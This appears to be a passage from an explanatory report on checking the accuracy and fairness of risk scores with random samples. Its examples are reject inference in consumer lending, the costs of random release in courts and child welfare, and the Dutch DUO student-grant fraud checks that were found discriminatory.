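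Correcting the training data helped less than improving how the score was tested. Of the nine correction methods the researchers tried, the best reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. They conclude that filling in outcomes for rejected applicants has modest potential to improve a score, whereas using the Bayesian estimate to choose how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%.

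Random approval is expensive. The random sample of 1,967 loans included about 1,300 bad ones, compared with about 770 at the usual rate. The company lost money on many of the extra bad loans, and borrowers who fell behind may have ended up with debts and damaged credit records. But some people who would normally have been rejected got a loan and repaid it.

If a lender may lawfully hold the protected attribute, it could also use such a sample to compare accuracy between groups, but it would need more cases. A group that made up a tenth of Monedo's sample would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

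### Why courts and hotlines can rarely do the same

In the invented court, judges would have to release about 320 randomly chosen defendants with a record to show that the average risk was 47.5% and not 42%. They would normally have detained about 175 of them. Roughly 100 of those 175 would go on to cause harm, which would burden victims and the courts, while the other 75 would avoid an unnecessary detention. If a child welfare agency dismissed calls at random, children would bear the risk.

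Randomising only close calls would be easier to defend, because reasonable officials might already disagree about them. But the agency would learn little about the people it always detains or always investigates.

An agency deciding whether to offer help may be able to use a randomised trial. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note that researchers can evaluate a model without bias on the people the trial assigned to no intervention, but that this wastes the data on everyone who received it, which matters because trials are costly. If a programme has too few places, a lottery denies help to people who might have needed it most, though some people would have missed out under any rule.

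### Random checks on Dutch students

Inspecting people at random is less dangerous than releasing them or lending to them at random. The Education Executive Agency (DUO) in the Netherlands pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and inspectors visit some of them to look for fraud. DUO used a risk score based on three factors to help choose whom to check. DataGuidance reports that vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had relied on "experience and common sense", without objective justification, and had selected about 21,500 students for checks between 2013 and 2022.

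The three facts did not include ethnicity. But in 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whose lawyers they had consulted had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, which DUO then commissioned to look for bias. Those students had all hired lawyers to fight fraud accusations, so the figure could not show how DUO had treated students in general.

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands gave Algorithm Audit group totals on students' origins at different stages of the process, for five years between 2014 and 2022. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent got more visits than others even when their assessed risk was low. So the score alone probably did not decide who got a visit. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* gives a likely reason,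 reporting that people knew by 2010 that DUO's employees mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. An analyst who had only the three facts would not know that names had influenced the selection.

The auditors also had results from a random sample of students. Such a sample shows how common misuse is among students neither the score nor staff would have picked, which makes it possible to check whether the score finds more misuse than chance. The audit concluded that risk profiling had been effective. But a profile that finds misuse can still burden one group unfairly, and the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination.

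The education minister withdrew the risk profiles and told DUO to check students at random. According to *DUO CUB*, a record of the case, a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. The following month, the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

Random checks spread the burden evenly, but they probably send inspectors to more students who have done nothing wrong. They also depend on inspectors judging every student by the same standard. Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in its external inspectors' reports. If inspectors were quicker to suspect students from some backgrounds, the results would be biased even in a random sample.
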